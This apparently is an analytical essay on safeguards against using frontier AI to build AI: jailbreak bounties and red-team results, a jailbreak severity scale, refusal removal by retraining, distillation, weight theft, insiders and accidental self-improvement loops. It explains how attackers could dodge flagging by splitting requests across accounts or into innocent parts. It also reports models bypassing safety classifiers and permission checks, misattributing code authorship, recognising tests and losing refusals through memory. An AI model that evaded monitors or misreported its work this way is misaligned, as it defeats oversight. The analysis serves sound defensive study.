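When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it announced that its external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. These tests covered only the cyber safeguards, and most of the hours were spent attacking a different model. According to Anthropic's system card, the public bounty used Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. Participants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one fairly simple task. A smaller private bounty on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded.

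The result is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a steady rate of discovery. If testers found universal jailbreaks at an average rate of one every 330 hours, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours. A company with 25 engineers could put in 1,000 hours in a working week. A serious attacker could also run highly automated attacks and go back to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. The participants could do neither, and they couldn't automate to that degree because they lacked API access.

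The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made faster progress. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer individual questions about offensive hacking. About two days later, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack as an agent. They could not reliably get it to carry out a whole long task, but they were still working on this when Anthropic released the model. The institute called these results interim and warned against ranking Fable against other models by how long the jailbreaks took.

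AI development consists mostly of long tasks, so the gap between answering a question and finishing a long task is encouraging. Anthropic's own automated attacker, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7, also did poorly, though it could send up to 400 messages per attempt and rewind whenever the safeguards blocked it. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7, both with their usual safeguards. But Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, found a method that got Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards to exploit a weakness in Firefox. It had developed the method on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it.

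Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but does not claim they are unbreakable. It wants any remaining jailbreaks to be so slow and expensive that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely. The need for a few days of expert work may deter a hobbyist, but that work would cost a very small part of the budget for training a frontier model.

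### The Amazon report and the export controls

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The controls required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

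Anthropic regarded the jailbreak as minor and thought it had reached only into the safety margin. When the company repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. This is Anthropic's own account of an episode that was costly and embarrassing for it, but comparing models is the right way to judge how much an attacker gained.

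Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The fix also made the classifiers flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If every new jailbreak leads to a similar fix, the safeguards could gradually become much more annoying for ordinary users.

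The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so a different one might still work. How much protection it represents also depends on the kind of harm. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That could be enough for a person who needs a single dangerous answer, although Anthropic says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. A person building an AI model needs many answers and would not get enough of them to continue.

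Repair time matters in the same way. An attacker might use a stolen password or a working exploit within hours, but training a model takes weeks or months. A repair that arrives after two weeks could therefore still stop most of the project, if someone discovers the jailbreak.

### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe how bad the Amazon jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic's draft has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score adds up four ratings:

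- *Capability gain*: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- *Breadth*: how many different tasks it works on.
- *Ease of weaponisation*: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- *Discoverability*: how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. The rating also depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that helps someone find the software flaw Log4Shell. In December 2021, before any tool could detect the flaw, that jailbreak would have been serious. It would now score zero because every scanner finds the flaw.

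The draft covers only cybersecurity, but it can be applied to a hypothetical jailbreak for AI development. Suppose engineers at a company with 20,000 chips find a way to get Fable to design and debug the software for a huge training run. The method also works for pretraining data and kernels. A skilled person needs half an hour to adapt it to each new task, and the company keeps it secret.

| Rating | Likely result | Reason |
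|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Low to high | Depends on how much better Fable is than Opus 5 and other companies' models, which the engineers can already use |
| Breadth | High | Works on several kinds of frontier development |
| Ease of weaponisation | Fairly low | Needs a skilled person for every task |
| Discoverability | Zero or close to it | Only one company knows about it |

Two of the four ratings are low, so the total would probably not be high. But the limit is supposed to prevent cases like this one, in which a well-funded company secretly uses Fable to build a frontier model. Discoverability matters for hacking because a public technique could lead to thousands of attacks, whereas in AI development one user with enough chips could do most of the damage.

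The four ratings also don't cover the user's compute or how long the jailbreak is likely to keep working. A jailbreak would get the same score whether the company or a student with eight chips used it, even if it stopped working after an afternoon. Reviewers could raise the company's score at their discretion, but a version for AI development should include both factors directly.

Other scoring systems would not fit this case any better. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores each technique from 0 to 10, and 40% of the score depends on how many companies and models the technique affects. A jailbreak that worked only on Fable would lose most of that 40%, even if Fable were the only model good enough to be worth jailbreaking.

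### Why thousands of requests are harder to hide

Building a model with a jailbroken AI takes a long series of useful answers, so safeguards have many chances to detect the attempt. Some other harms can take only one answer, such as the missing step in a dangerous recipe.

Suppose each request independently has a 5% chance of triggering a flag. The probability that 100 requests all go unflagged is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Half of all users would trigger a flag within their first 14 requests. A safeguard that misses 95% of individual requests could therefore still detect almost every serious project.

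Harmless users get flagged too, so suppose the company reviews only accounts with at least three flags in 100 requests. This would catch about 88% of the people in this example. If 0.05% of harmless requests trigger a flag, only about one ordinary user in 50,000 would reach three. The company could have a person check every account that reaches three before taking action.

This depends heavily on each request having an independent chance of being flagged. If 5% of the possible wordings always trigger the classifier and the other 95% never do, the average flag rate is still 5%, but someone who picks one wording at random and sticks to it has a 95% chance of getting all 100 requests through. A universal jailbreak has much the same effect, because once someone has found one, their later requests give the classifier few new chances to catch them. The best opportunity is often earlier, when the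 person is still experimenting and triggering many flags.

A person could also spread the 100 requests over 50 accounts. About five accounts would then get a flag, and almost none would get more than one. Each flagged account would look like an ordinary user flagged by mistake. To find the project, the company would have to connect the accounts, perhaps by noticing that they share payment details or work on the same code.

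The hardest case is work split into parts that are innocent by themselves. Each part is as likely to be flagged as any harmless request, so counting flags no longer helps. Anthropic reported in September that Trajectory Labs had used this approach against Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. In about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests, the testers found no universal jailbreak and could not get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. But in ten sessions they split the task into requests that Anthropic's rules allow, such as repairing a flaw or explaining how it works. In four of those sessions, they got a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the critical steps.

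The same approach would probably be easier in AI development. An attacker has to aim an exploit at a target at some point, and that step is hard to disguise. Training a large model has few steps like that, because most of the work is ordinary programming and debugging. A person could give the innocent-looking parts to Fable and have Opus 5, which has no AI-development classifier, put them together.

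According to Anthropic, Fable 5's lead over the company's other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex. Someone who splits a project into small, unconnected pieces gives up much of that lead, and has to do the planning themselves or leave it to a weaker model. A safeguard that forces people to work this way still slows them down, even if it never detects them.

A model may also evade safeguards without being asked. When Anthropic monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1, it found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task. These cases and some other misconduct together made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. An agent that hits a block while working on a training system might therefore reword the request without anyone telling it to. A company that counts only the requests that stay blocked would miss this, so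 it should also check what the agent did after each block.

### Testing the AI-development classifier

Almost all the published evidence on jailbreak safeguards concerns subjects other than AI development. Cunningham and colleagues tested questions about weapons, and the bounty hunters, the UK institute and Trajectory Labs attacked cyber safeguards. Anthropic's June and September system cards report no robustness test of the classifier for AI development, although the June card describes what it is meant to block. Outsiders therefore can't tell from these cards how long a skilled attacker would need to get past the classifier.

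The cyber results show that the general design can work, but they don't show that it would work for AI-development requests. Anthropic trained its cyber classifiers on a collection of clearly forbidden exchanges and then on attacks by its automated testers. Forbidden AI-development requests are harder to tell apart from permitted ones. A classifier for them could recognise the subject very well and still be easy to fool about the scale of the project.

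AI companies do little to encourage outsiders to look for weaknesses in their safeguards. After the export controls, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises the channel for letting researchers publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, but points out that it pays nothing and covers only cybersecurity. Most other AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

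A useful test should last longer than a typical bounty attempt. Anthropic could give several teams the same large training project and compute. Some would have only Opus 5, some would also have Fable 5.2 with its safeguards and permission to attack them, and the rest would have Fable 5.2 without the AI-development limit. The limit would be working if the teams attacking the safeguards progressed no faster than those with only Opus 5, and failing if they kept up with the unrestricted teams, even if nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The test should also record how soon Anthropic's monitoring detected each attacking team, because a warning in the second week would be far more useful than one after the team had finished training its model.

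## Closing the routes that need no jailbreak

Even a classifier that nobody can break protects only the model behind it. Someone who wants AI help to build AI can use a different model, or obtain the same model without its classifiers. The easiest option is to download a model that its developer gives away.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the weights of its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It codes nearly as well as the best closed models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave it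 55 points overall, behind Opus 5.5 with 58 but ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra with 53. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, so the gap is probably wider now.

Western companies publish weights too. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, and Amazon released those of Ergo on 1 December. The Rundown AI reported that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Opus 5.5 passed 85% at ten times the cost.

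Estimates of the lag range from about four months to ten. In May, Epoch AI put the average since January at four months on its general capability index. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for hacking in October. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on a range of subjects in April and found it about eight months behind.

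The choice of test explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Models may do better on public tests because the questions have leaked into their training data. Epoch AI's estimate of four months may also be too low. That lag was equivalent to eight points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

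None of these estimates is about AI research in particular, and the lag varies a lot between skills. In a joint British and American hacking test in July, Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, scored 32.2%, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Part of the test measured whether a model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*). Coding is closer to AI development than hacking is, so the smaller gap on coding is probably the better guide here.

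One of Moonshot's internal tests also provides a little direct evidence. K3.1 Pro was training a controller to make a simulated human body walk. When changing the training reward did not improve the arm movements, the model stopped adjusting the reward and studied how the simulator behaved. The agents in Salvaggio's example failed to change course in this way. However, Moonshot chose to write about a success, so the test may not show how the model usually behaves.

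Such a model is cheap to use through Moonshot, which charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Opus 5.5. Running it privately is harder because it has roughly three trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, the weights take up 1.5 terabytes, far more than one chip can hold. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card caught up with frontier models within a year.

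A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its defences. As AISI points out, the developer can no longer monitor use, ban anyone or withdraw the model, and it cannot make users run a classifier.

### Removing refusals by retraining

The main safeguard left in a downloaded model is refusal training, and anyone who has the weights can train the model further. In *Illusory Safety* (2025), Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI tested how well refusals survive this. They retrained one open-weight model (a smaller relative of DeepSeek R1) and three closed models that customers could retrain through the developer's own service. Before retraining, the four models refused almost every harmful request, and none scored above 6% on a measure of how specific and convincing their harmful answers were. Afterwards they refused very few, and all scored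 above 80%.

Retraining can damage a model. One version of the R1 relative scored over 93%, but it had stopped reasoning and its answers were much worse. Someone who wants a capable research assistant would have to avoid this damage, and the version behind the main result shows that this is possible.

The models in that study are long out of date, but the weakness remains. In 2026, AISI still described refusals as often easy to reverse for anyone with the weights. Its testers did not even need to retrain DeepSeek V4 Pro. When it occasionally refused a hacking task, they got past the refusal by asking again a few times. Developers of closed models have better options, because they still run the retrained version. Murphy and colleagues said that a simple filter on the answers would have stopped their attack, and the classifiers Anthropic has since built include such filters.

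When someone deliberately uses an open-weight model to build more capable AI, refusals are usually a minor obstacle, because most AI development looks like ordinary programming. Retraining matters more for making the model stronger than for removing its refusals. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further instead of pretraining a new model, and the score on Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks rose from about 56% to 61%. This took a great deal of compute, but another company with enough chips could do the same from the published weights.

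Any defence has to be in the weights before release. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training data. This should be harder to undo than a trained refusal, because anyone who wants the skill back has to teach it from scratch. The same method would suit AI development poorly, since removing everything about machine learning would badly weaken a model that people want for coding.

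Murphy and colleagues suggested research on models that stop working when someone tries to retrain them. If this succeeded, nobody could use published weights as the starting point for a stronger model. But it would also remove one of the main reasons to publish weights, which is to let other people adapt the model. Until such models exist, Murphy and colleagues advise developers to assess each model as if its refusals were already gone.

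### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, gives a developer some of a closed model's abilities without its weights. This can be very cheap. Five billion tokens of answers would cost $100,000 at $20 per million, the price of Opus 5.5's output. The questions don't have to be about AI. They could be mathematics problems or requests for ordinary code, which a classifier for AI-development requests isn't designed to flag. This is why Anthropic has a separate classifier for distillation.

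In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It says they have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, sent requests through resellers that hide who the customer is, and used software that switched to another provider when one blocked them.

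The agencies also say the companies check answer quality to detect countermeasures. That counts against the hidden weakening Anthropic first planned for Fable 5, because a rival that already tests answers for tampering would probably have noticed it, while a student would not.

Several companies reported earlier evidence of distillation. Just Security recounts that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024, and that Google has reported similar attempts against Gemini. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made their own accusations early in 2026.

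The Chinese Embassy in Washington denied the accusations that came before the September advisory. TechRadar quoted it as saying that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". Reuters reported in November that in July talks Chinese officials had instead defended distillation as a standard technique. It is standard for developers to distil their own large models into smaller ones, but the dispute is over distilling someone else's model against the terms of use.

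It is less clear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The agencies call it the core of the companies' strategy, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Moonshot attributes K3.1 Pro's improvement to its own large-scale reinforcement learning. The agencies and Moonshot could both be right, since a model can learn the basics of a skill from another model's answers and then improve through reinforcement learning. A few billion distilled tokens are a tiny fraction of the trillions in a pretraining run, so distillation cannot replace the rest of the training.

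Distillers spread their requests over many providers, so no single company sees the whole campaign. In April, the White House announced plans to share information about such attempts with AI companies and help them coordinate, according to Security Management. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plans would worry Chinese labs. Sharing information addresses each company's partial view of a campaign, but it will do little if resellers can open new accounts faster than the companies close them.

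### Stealing the weights

Someone who steals a closed model's weights can use all of its abilities without the classifiers that normally guard them. In its June system card, Anthropic acknowledged that a sophisticated, well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to Mythos 5's unguarded biology abilities, for example by stealing the weights. The company did not think that states were making this a priority, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market. Although Anthropic was discussing biology, stolen weights would also give a state the model's AI research abilities.

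A stolen model gives the thief a temporary head start. If open-weight models are six months behind, anyone can download something about as good within roughly six months of the theft. The thief can gain more by using the stolen model to build the next one, but that requires a lot of chips, which a state is more likely to have than a criminal group.

The size of the weights file makes it harder to steal. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the company lets only 50 gigabytes a day leave the systems that hold them. Copying the whole file out would take 40 days, long enough for someone to notice. The company can also keep the weights on as few machines as possible, though a model with millions of users has to run on many.

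Getting into a running model is a less serious breach than copying it, because a company that discovers intruders can shut them out but can't recall a stolen file. In April, Anthropic investigated claims that unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos.

### Insiders

An employee may have the best model and permission to use it. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their strongest models internally for weeks or months before release. Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. Some staff can also use helpful-only versions. An insider may also have access to the company's chips, which would remove the compute shortage that limits most others on the deliberate pathway.

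Employees can also take what they know elsewhere. In 2024, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for allegedly stealing AI trade secrets for two Chinese companies.

Misuse by an insider is hard to recognise from the requests. Inside an AI company, the model is meant to help build AI, so a classifier for AI-development requests would flag nearly everyone. It makes more sense to watch for unapproved training runs or copies of the weights where there shouldn't be any. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies count how many people have each level of access, log what they do with it and vet those with the most.

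The company can also require a second person to approve any large training run or export of weights, so that no employee has the authority to do either alone. The rule has to cover agents too, and an agent should never count as the second person, because an employee could tell it to pass off its code as a person's, as Mythos 5 once tried to do unprompted.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Neither law sets a minimum standard for the safeguards. The EU's code of practice goes further by committing its signatories to protect against insider threats. Delaney and colleagues suggest giving regulators the details of the defences in confidence, because publishing them could help a malicious employee. The two state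 laws might not cover an employee who secretly trained a better coding model, since that is not clearly a catastrophic risk.

### What refusal achieves when free models are close behind

Refusing may seem pointless for the leader if a freely available model is only months behind. This objection is strongest for Opus 5.5, where Anthropic also restricts requests for AI development. Kimi K3.1 Pro came within a point of Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench, costs half as much and doesn't have Anthropic's classifiers. A customer whose request is flagged can switch to it in minutes. Rivals will switch, leaving safety researchers who prefer Claude to put up with the false positives. The restriction may also bring more business to developers that publish their weights.

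The best reply is that a few months can matter a lot. Cunningham and colleagues used a rough rate of a fourfold gain in research productivity per 16 points on Epoch AI's index. At that rate, the eight-point gap from May means a twofold difference in productivity. If labour and compute matter equally, doubling research labour makes discovery about 1.4 times as fast. A company limited to the best open-weight model would then find new methods at about 70% of the pace it could manage with the best closed one. The real difference is probably smaller, because staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

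The same lag also matters more when progress is fast. If automated research compressed three years of progress into one, a four-month lag would equal a year of progress at the old rate. A developer that put off restricting its model until research had sped up would have to build the safeguard in a hurry.

Compute matters as much as the lag, because better advice is worth little to someone who cannot act on it.

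| Who wants help | Effect of refusal if open models are 4 months behind | Effect if they are 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with a few rented chips | Very small, since they can run few experiments anyway | Small |
| A company with several thousand chips and no strong model of its own | A modest delay | A serious delay |
| A leading AI company | Almost none, since it has its own model | Almost none |

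Refusal therefore mostly affects the companies in the middle row, and at the present lag it probably delays them by weeks or months. That delay is useful if false positives are rare, but it doesn't stop anyone from eventually getting the ability. It also depends on the other closed developers refusing, which they mostly don't. If distillation accounts for much of the open models' progress, blocking it could achieve more than refusing AI-development requests, because a longer lag would make every refusal more effective.

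### Checking customers and buyers of compute

An AI company cannot tell from a piece of training code whether it will run on eight chips or 50,000, but the company renting out the chips knows who is paying, how many chips they have and for how long, without having to read their code.

Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. One chip performing 400 trillion useful operations per second would need about 460 years to do this, so finishing in three months would take around 1,900 chips. At $2.50 per chip per hour, that would cost about $10 million. A cloud provider would almost certainly notice a customer of that size. It could require anyone who rents more than, say, 1,000 chips for a month to prove their identity, explain what they are training and show how they will test it for dangerous abilities. A student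 or a small university group would never reach the limit.

The limit would have to fall over time. If algorithms double in efficiency every eight months, as Lermen estimates, a run that needs 1,900 chips today will need about 670 in a year. According to Epoch AI's figures, Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, apparently with about a tenth of the training compute, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative. As the limit falls, it would catch more harmless customers.

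A determined company could split its order between several providers or rent through subsidiaries. Providers could catch some of this by comparing records. They would not catch a company that owns its chips, or someone who retrains an open-weight model on a few dozen chips. Retraining an open-weight model is the more realistic project for a person with little money.

Compute records could also make the limits on closed models fairer. If Anthropic extended its verification programmes to AI researchers, it could ask each applicant's cloud provider to confirm that the applicant rents only a few chips. Most students and safety researchers would pass this check, and the provider's confirmation would be harder to fake than a project description. Identity checks alone are weaker, because a reseller can pass one and then sell access to anyone.

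Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out much of the world's AI compute and also develop AI models, so under such a scheme smaller developers would have to tell their competitors what they were training. A regulator or another independent body could hold the records instead, and tell the AI company only whether a customer was above or below the limit.

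## Tracing how self-improvement could start by accident

Refusals, customer checks and secured model weights hinder a person who wants to build AI, but they would not have stopped the bug-fixing agents described at the beginning, which had permission for everything they did. A self-improvement loop could start by accident in several ways, some of them close to what companies already do on purpose.

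### An agent that trains a helper

Suppose a retailer tells an agent to keep sorting customer complaints as cheaply as it can. Two million complaints arrive each year, at about 500 tokens each, so reading them all would take a billion tokens and cost $4,000 at $4 per million. Instead, the agent labels 20,000 of them, trains a small open-weight model on those examples, and uses that model to sort the rest for a few dollars. Nobody told the agent to train a model, but doing so is sensible engineering, and the small model is much less capable than the agent.

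The helper is more worrying when it takes over part of the agent's own decision-making. For example, an agent that tries many plans could train a small model to predict which ones will work. The small model can only make these predictions, but with its help the agent may solve problems it couldn't solve alone.

Self-improvement could start by accident only if an agent has a goal with no natural stopping point, access to compute and enough skill to train a model. Agents already have some of this skill. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten kinds of model misbehavior, such as deceiving or flattering users, and had them devise training methods and data to reduce each one. The best methods reduced the misbehavior, and the retrained models kept most of their general ability.

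But people had given the agents that task. There is much less evidence that an agent would start such a job unprompted and end up with a system clearly stronger than itself. *Anthropic says world needs option to slow AI development* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported in June that two senior people at Anthropic thought AI could not yet build better AI on its own. If an agent did start, the first visible sign would probably be an unexplained compute bill or a model file that nobody had requested.

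### Notes and tools that later agents inherit

Later agents can use a helper or a trick only if it outlasts the task. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as four parts that can change: its model, memory, tools and workflow. After each task, an update rule changes one or more of these parts, using a record of what the agent did and feedback on how well the task went. Such a system can improve without any agent aiming at improvement, as long as each agent leaves what worked where later agents will read it and act on it.

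The earliest sign would be agents starting unfamiliar tasks with a method that isn't in their instructions. The company could confirm it by giving the same tasks to agents with an empty folder and comparing the results.

So far, such collections do not reliably keep improving. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), reports that a growing store of skills can make the right one harder to find and lower an agent's performance. Somebody has to prune the collection, or an agent has to become good at pruning it. Like other improvements to a scaffold, these gains also tend to run out unless they are trained into the model's weights.

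### Successful runs that become training data

Accidental self-improvement reaches the weights when a developer trains the next model on records of what its agents did. Yang and colleagues describe a loop in which a model gathers its own training data, selects the best, learns from it and then refines its answers, while an automated evaluator tracks progress. They present the complete loop as a goal for the field, but methods already exist for every stage.

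Suppose a company that forecasts electricity demand runs 300 agents on an open-weight model to build and repair forecasting models. A run counts as a success if it reduces the forecasting error, and at first 40% of runs succeed.

In month 1, one agent writes a script that tries twenty ideas on a small part of the data, then tests the best one on all of it. The agent saves the script to a shared folder. Runs that use the script succeed 60% of the time, and half of the month's runs use it, so the overall success rate rises from 40% to 50%. If someone deleted the folder, the rate would fall back to 40%.

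In month 2, an automated job retrains the model on the successful runs. Half of all runs used small trials, but 60% of the successful ones did. If the new model repeats each habit as often as it appears in the training examples, it will start with small trials 60% of the time, even with an empty folder.

In month 3, the next retraining raises that share to 69%. Since the model now runs small trials without the script, the agents use the folder for a new tool that reads the results of old experiments and suggests the next ones.

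In month 4, someone complains that the monthly retraining job is slow, and an agent picks up the request. The agent treats the job like any other training problem, runs small trials on it, and makes it faster and better at choosing examples, which means the agents are now improving the process that produces their successors.

| Month | Runs that start with small trials | Success rate | Success rate with the folder deleted |
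|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 60% | 52% | 52% |
| 3 | 69% | 54% | 54% |
| 4 | 77% | 55% | 55% |

These figures cover only the small trials, not the later tools. Each retraining multiplies the odds that a run uses the method by 1.5 (60% divided by 40%), even if nobody prefers the method or knows about it.

The last column matters most. In month 1 the gain is in a folder that anyone can read and delete, but by month 2 it is in the weights, where no one can do either. A company that inspected only the folder would see the same script in both months.

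The table also shows why such a loop might stop improving the model. The gain from one method shrinks each month and can never take the success rate above 60%. Progress continues only if the improved model also writes better tools than the old one. The AIDE² experiment did not clearly show that this happens. A company that rents a hosted model can start this loop only if the developer lets customers retrain it, as OpenAI has done with some of its GPT models.

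### A search that finds more than its target

Automated searches, such as autoresearch, try many changes and keep those that raise a score. People usually set one up for a narrow goal, such as making a program faster. But if the search can edit something that affects the whole system, such as the training code or the choice of training data, a change that raises the narrow score may also improve the system in many other ways.

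The choice of training data can have a surprisingly wide effect. Yang and colleagues describe a project that used a model to filter web pages for quality. A fairly small model trained on the filtered pages reached 64% on a broad test of knowledge, with 40% less compute than the previous best method. The project's researchers wanted a general improvement, but a search for cleaner data meant only to save storage could find the same kind of filter.

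Training a model toward a narrow target can also give it an ability that nobody intended. Lermen cites an experiment in which researchers retrained open-weight models on a frontier model's chemistry answers. The frontier model's safeguards were on, so its answers should have been harmless, but the retrained models also became better at dangerous chemistry.

The first sign would be higher scores on tests unrelated to the target. Most developers would be pleased and might not look into it. Higher scores on the target alone would be a much weaker sign. Pu and colleagues cite a case in which the score used to decide which changes to keep went up while outside checks found the results less correct.

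What is still missing is a large gain, because the small searches so far have found mostly modest ones.

### A threshold that nobody notices

Failing to notice a gain in capability can turn a manageable surprise into an accident, even though it doesn't make the system any more capable. A gain can go unnoticed simply because it happens between tests or because nobody tests that ability.

Infrequent testing makes this more likely. By Lermen's figures, effective compute at the frontier doubles every 3.7 months, so a developer that tests every six months would be testing models built with about three times as much effective compute each time. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists as one limitation of its misalignment assessment that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale."

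Staff can't make up for this by reading what the agents write. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents producing 1,000 tokens a second would write about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand full-time readers could read about 100 million words a day, or roughly one word in every 10,000. They would probably also get careless, since people who supervise a reliable machine tend to stop checking it.

Tests can also miss an ability if a model behaves differently during them. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found signs that the model recognised a test in 29% of test transcripts, although it mentioned this in only about 1%. Outside reviewers often depend on what the developer has already found. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the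 report and describes itself as "relatively lightweight".

Very little more is needed for self-improvement to start by accident here. METR and Anthropic both checked whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's threshold and still couldn't be sure. The forecasting company has no threshold and no reason to test for one, so the first visible sign might be a customer or employee asking how the agents did something nobody thought they could do.

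### What a successor inherits besides ability

A loop that keeps successful runs will also keep their flaws, and it may discard safety habits. If the forecasting company's agents refuse a request, the run never counts as a success, so refusals never reach the training data. A careful check that takes time and rarely matters will become rarer with each retraining, through the same process that made small trials more common.

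Shao and colleagues found a large loss of this kind without changing any weights. They had an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight coding model, work through a set of real software bugs three times and write down strategies that helped. Then they asked it for harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

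Deleting the notes would undo this damage because the model never changed. The damage would be much harder to undo if a developer had trained the next model on the agent's runs. Shao and colleagues tested models that had retrained on tasks the models had generated themselves. Safety scores fell for every model, and the decline was gradual in the two that were followed over time. Some were base models, which have not yet had refusal training, so they had less safety to lose than a finished product would. But a separate agent that operates a computer also became less safe after training itself. It followed harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

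An agent can also learn from its memory to chase approval. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and their scores. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had scored well before, even though it was bad for the user or the business. In one case, a medical agent reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. The researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents would be misled by real records.

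A single bad instruction can last for many generations. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment with Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both another agent and its own method of rewriting. Researchers planted tasks that involved websites with self-signed certificates, which no outside authority vouches for. The system then added a standing instruction to skip the check that confirms a website's identity. Later versions inherited the instruction and still wrote insecure code after the researchers had gone back to harmless tasks.

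#### Traits that pass through generated data

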